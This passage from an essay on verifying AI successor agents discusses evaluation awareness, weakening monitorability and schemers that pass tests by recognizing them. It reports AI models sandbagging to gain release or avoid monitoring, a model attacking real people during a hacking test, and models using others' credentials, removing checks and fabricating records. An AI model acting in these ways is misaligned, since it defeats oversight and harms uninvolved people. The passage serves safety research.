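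The test may underestimate both the researchers and Fable. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Picking a promising proposal is also a different task from detecting a flaw in a finished agent. Still, Christiano's stronger notion of alignment requires each agent to judge its successors well, and these results give no reason to assume that a model good at programming will also be good at judging its successors.

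Researchers often disagreed even on pairs of proposals chosen for their clarity. When Baig and colleagues counted only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them, so a test like this can't be used to certify an agent whose judgment has surpassed theirs.

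### Agents that recognize a test

Checking a successor by watching what it does assumes that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release. Developers also monitor models in use, typically by having one AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

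Passing a test is much weaker evidence that an agent is safe if a scheming agent can recognize the test. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a successor is scheming, a safe agent passes the test 95 percent of the time, and a schemer that doesn't recognize the test passes 5 percent of the time. A pass then lowers the chance of scheming to 0.6 percent. But if the schemer recognizes 90 percent of tests and acts like a safe agent in those, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.1 percent.

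A model can notice that it is being tested without changing its behavior, though the two are easy to confuse. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines a measure from Anthropic's own audits, the share of conversations in which a model's internal signals link its awareness of a test to a specific choice. The figure was 43 percent for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness affected behavior, or whether it made the model look safer or less safe.

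Awareness of being tested can make a model look less safe. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives figures from a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Much seemed to depend on how a model interpreted the test's purpose. Models succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts where they correctly identified it as respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 percent where they mistook it for resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real work.

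OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in real work. A test can therefore help to show that a successor is at least as good as its base agent, even if it can't show that either is safe enough to belong to S. The comparison becomes less reliable if the successor recognizes more often than its base agent that it is being tested, which may be common. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In the same line of research, OpenAI found that its models reasoned more about grading and oversight during some training meant only to make them more capable, so the improvement step may itself make the next check less informative.

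Models could also do badly on tests on purpose. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, which Kumari describes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, discusses models that hide what they can do in order to improve their chances of release or avoid monitoring. That would undermine an inability argument, which depends on the agent failing at certain tasks. Clymer and colleagues therefore require developers to train the agent on those tasks before concluding that it can't do them.

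Bad behavior in a test is still informative. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model seems to think nothing is real. A failed test should therefore count for more than a passed one when checking a successor.

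OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors, giving them a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. Like Christiano's plan to have the overseer look for bad inputs, this gives the checker more resources than the agent it checks. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost ones. If the same auditors find nothing wrong with a successor, the new model may have improved, or it may be better at recognizing their scenarios. OpenAI warns that models may easily identify a test environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation.
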